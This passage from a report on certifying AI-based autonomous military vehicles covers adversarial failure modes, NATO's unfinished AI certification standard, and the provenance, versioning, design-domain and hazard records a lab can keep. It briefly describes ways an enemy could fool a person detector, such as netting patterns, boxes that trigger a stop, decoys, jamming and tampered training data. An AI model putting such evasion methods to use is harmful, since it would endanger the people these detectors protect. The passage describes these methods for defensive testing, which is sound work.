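All of these standards need additions for military use, because an enemy can deliberately cause failures that would otherwise be rare. Suppose the detector misses one person in 1,000 in tests, and every miss involves the same rare pattern of netting. In a civil setting, that pattern would turn up by chance about once in 1,000 encounters. An enemy who discovers it could hang the netting along a supply road, and the detector would miss everyone behind it. More random tests would measure the miss rate more precisely but would not make the vehicle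 harder to deceive.

An enemy can also exploit a response designed for safety. Engineers of civilian vehicles usually treat stopping as safe, and the lidar monitor stops the vehicle for any large object. An enemy could therefore use a few cardboard boxes to halt a convoy within artillery range. The safety case for military use has to weigh the danger of stopping against the danger of driving on, and soldiers may need a way to clear a false alarm remotely.

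The team should therefore have people who did not design the vehicle try to deceive it. They might test decoys, jamming, dazzling lights and false position signals, then consider whether someone could have tampered with the training data. The first issue of the SAE and EUROCAE standard will not cover information security, but EUROCAE is preparing a separate security report, also due at the end of December 2026. The UK Ministry of Defence has recognised the wider problem for some time in Defence Standard 00-055. The contents list of the standard's superseded issue, *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2016), includes an annex on "Unique Military Risk".

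### NATO's certification standard

NATO has been working on a certification standard for responsible AI since February 2023, when its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board first met. The board was to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). Almost three years after that deadline, the timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November, recorded the start of the work but no completed standard.

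The board's terms of reference describe a process standard, which would govern how organisations develop and use AI. Even when finished, it would not give individual drones a NATO safety certificate. NATO's own bodies would have to comply, but member countries could choose whether to use it. In its 2024 strategy, NATO still listed recommended practices for testing and certifying AI as work to be done.

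Practical testing has moved faster. In March 2026 NATO began its first test and evaluation campaign at a range for uncrewed systems in Latvia. For now, a British laboratory may find the range more useful than the standard, if it records the results well enough to use them in the UK.

### What a laboratory can use now

A research team can adopt the parts these documents share without following any of them in full. Four records would be useful under almost any standard that later applies.

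| Record | What the camp vehicle's team writes down |
|---|---|
| Data provenance | Where and when each batch of images came from, which camera took them, who labelled them and who checked the labels |
| Version control | The exact data, code, settings and model behind each version, any conversion for the vehicle's computer, and the trials that used it |
| Operational design domain | The permitted light, weather, surfaces and speeds, the postures and clothing the detector must handle, and what is excluded |
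| Hazard log | Each hazard, its possible causes, the safeguards, the evidence and any doubts that remain |

The team should write an operational design domain for the detector as well as the vehicle. "Daylight" may be precise enough for a driver's manual but not for the detector, whose performance also depends on the angle of the sun and the contrast between a uniform and the grass. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) used a method in line with EASA's guidance to define a domain for a learned part of a collision avoidance system, and the result was more detailed than earlier domains for the same use.

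These records also help the team prepare for its first meeting with a regulator. EASA suggests that authorities ask early what a system should not be used for, how its developers selected and labelled the data, and how operators will notice if its performance declines. A team with the four records can answer most of these questions in an afternoon.

These records are just as useful when something goes wrong. Suppose that after a year and 26 versions of the detector, an engineer discovers that a contractor had labelled 1,200 crouching soldiers as bushes. The provenance record shows that the mislabelled images all came in one delivery in May. Version control shows that the team used them to train versions 10 to 18 and replaced them in version 19. Each version drove for 60 hours, so 540 hours of trials are in doubt and the other 1,020 are unaffected. Without the records, the team would have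 to doubt all 1,560 hours. The engineer adds the error to the hazard log, next to the claim that the vehicle stops for people who are crouching.
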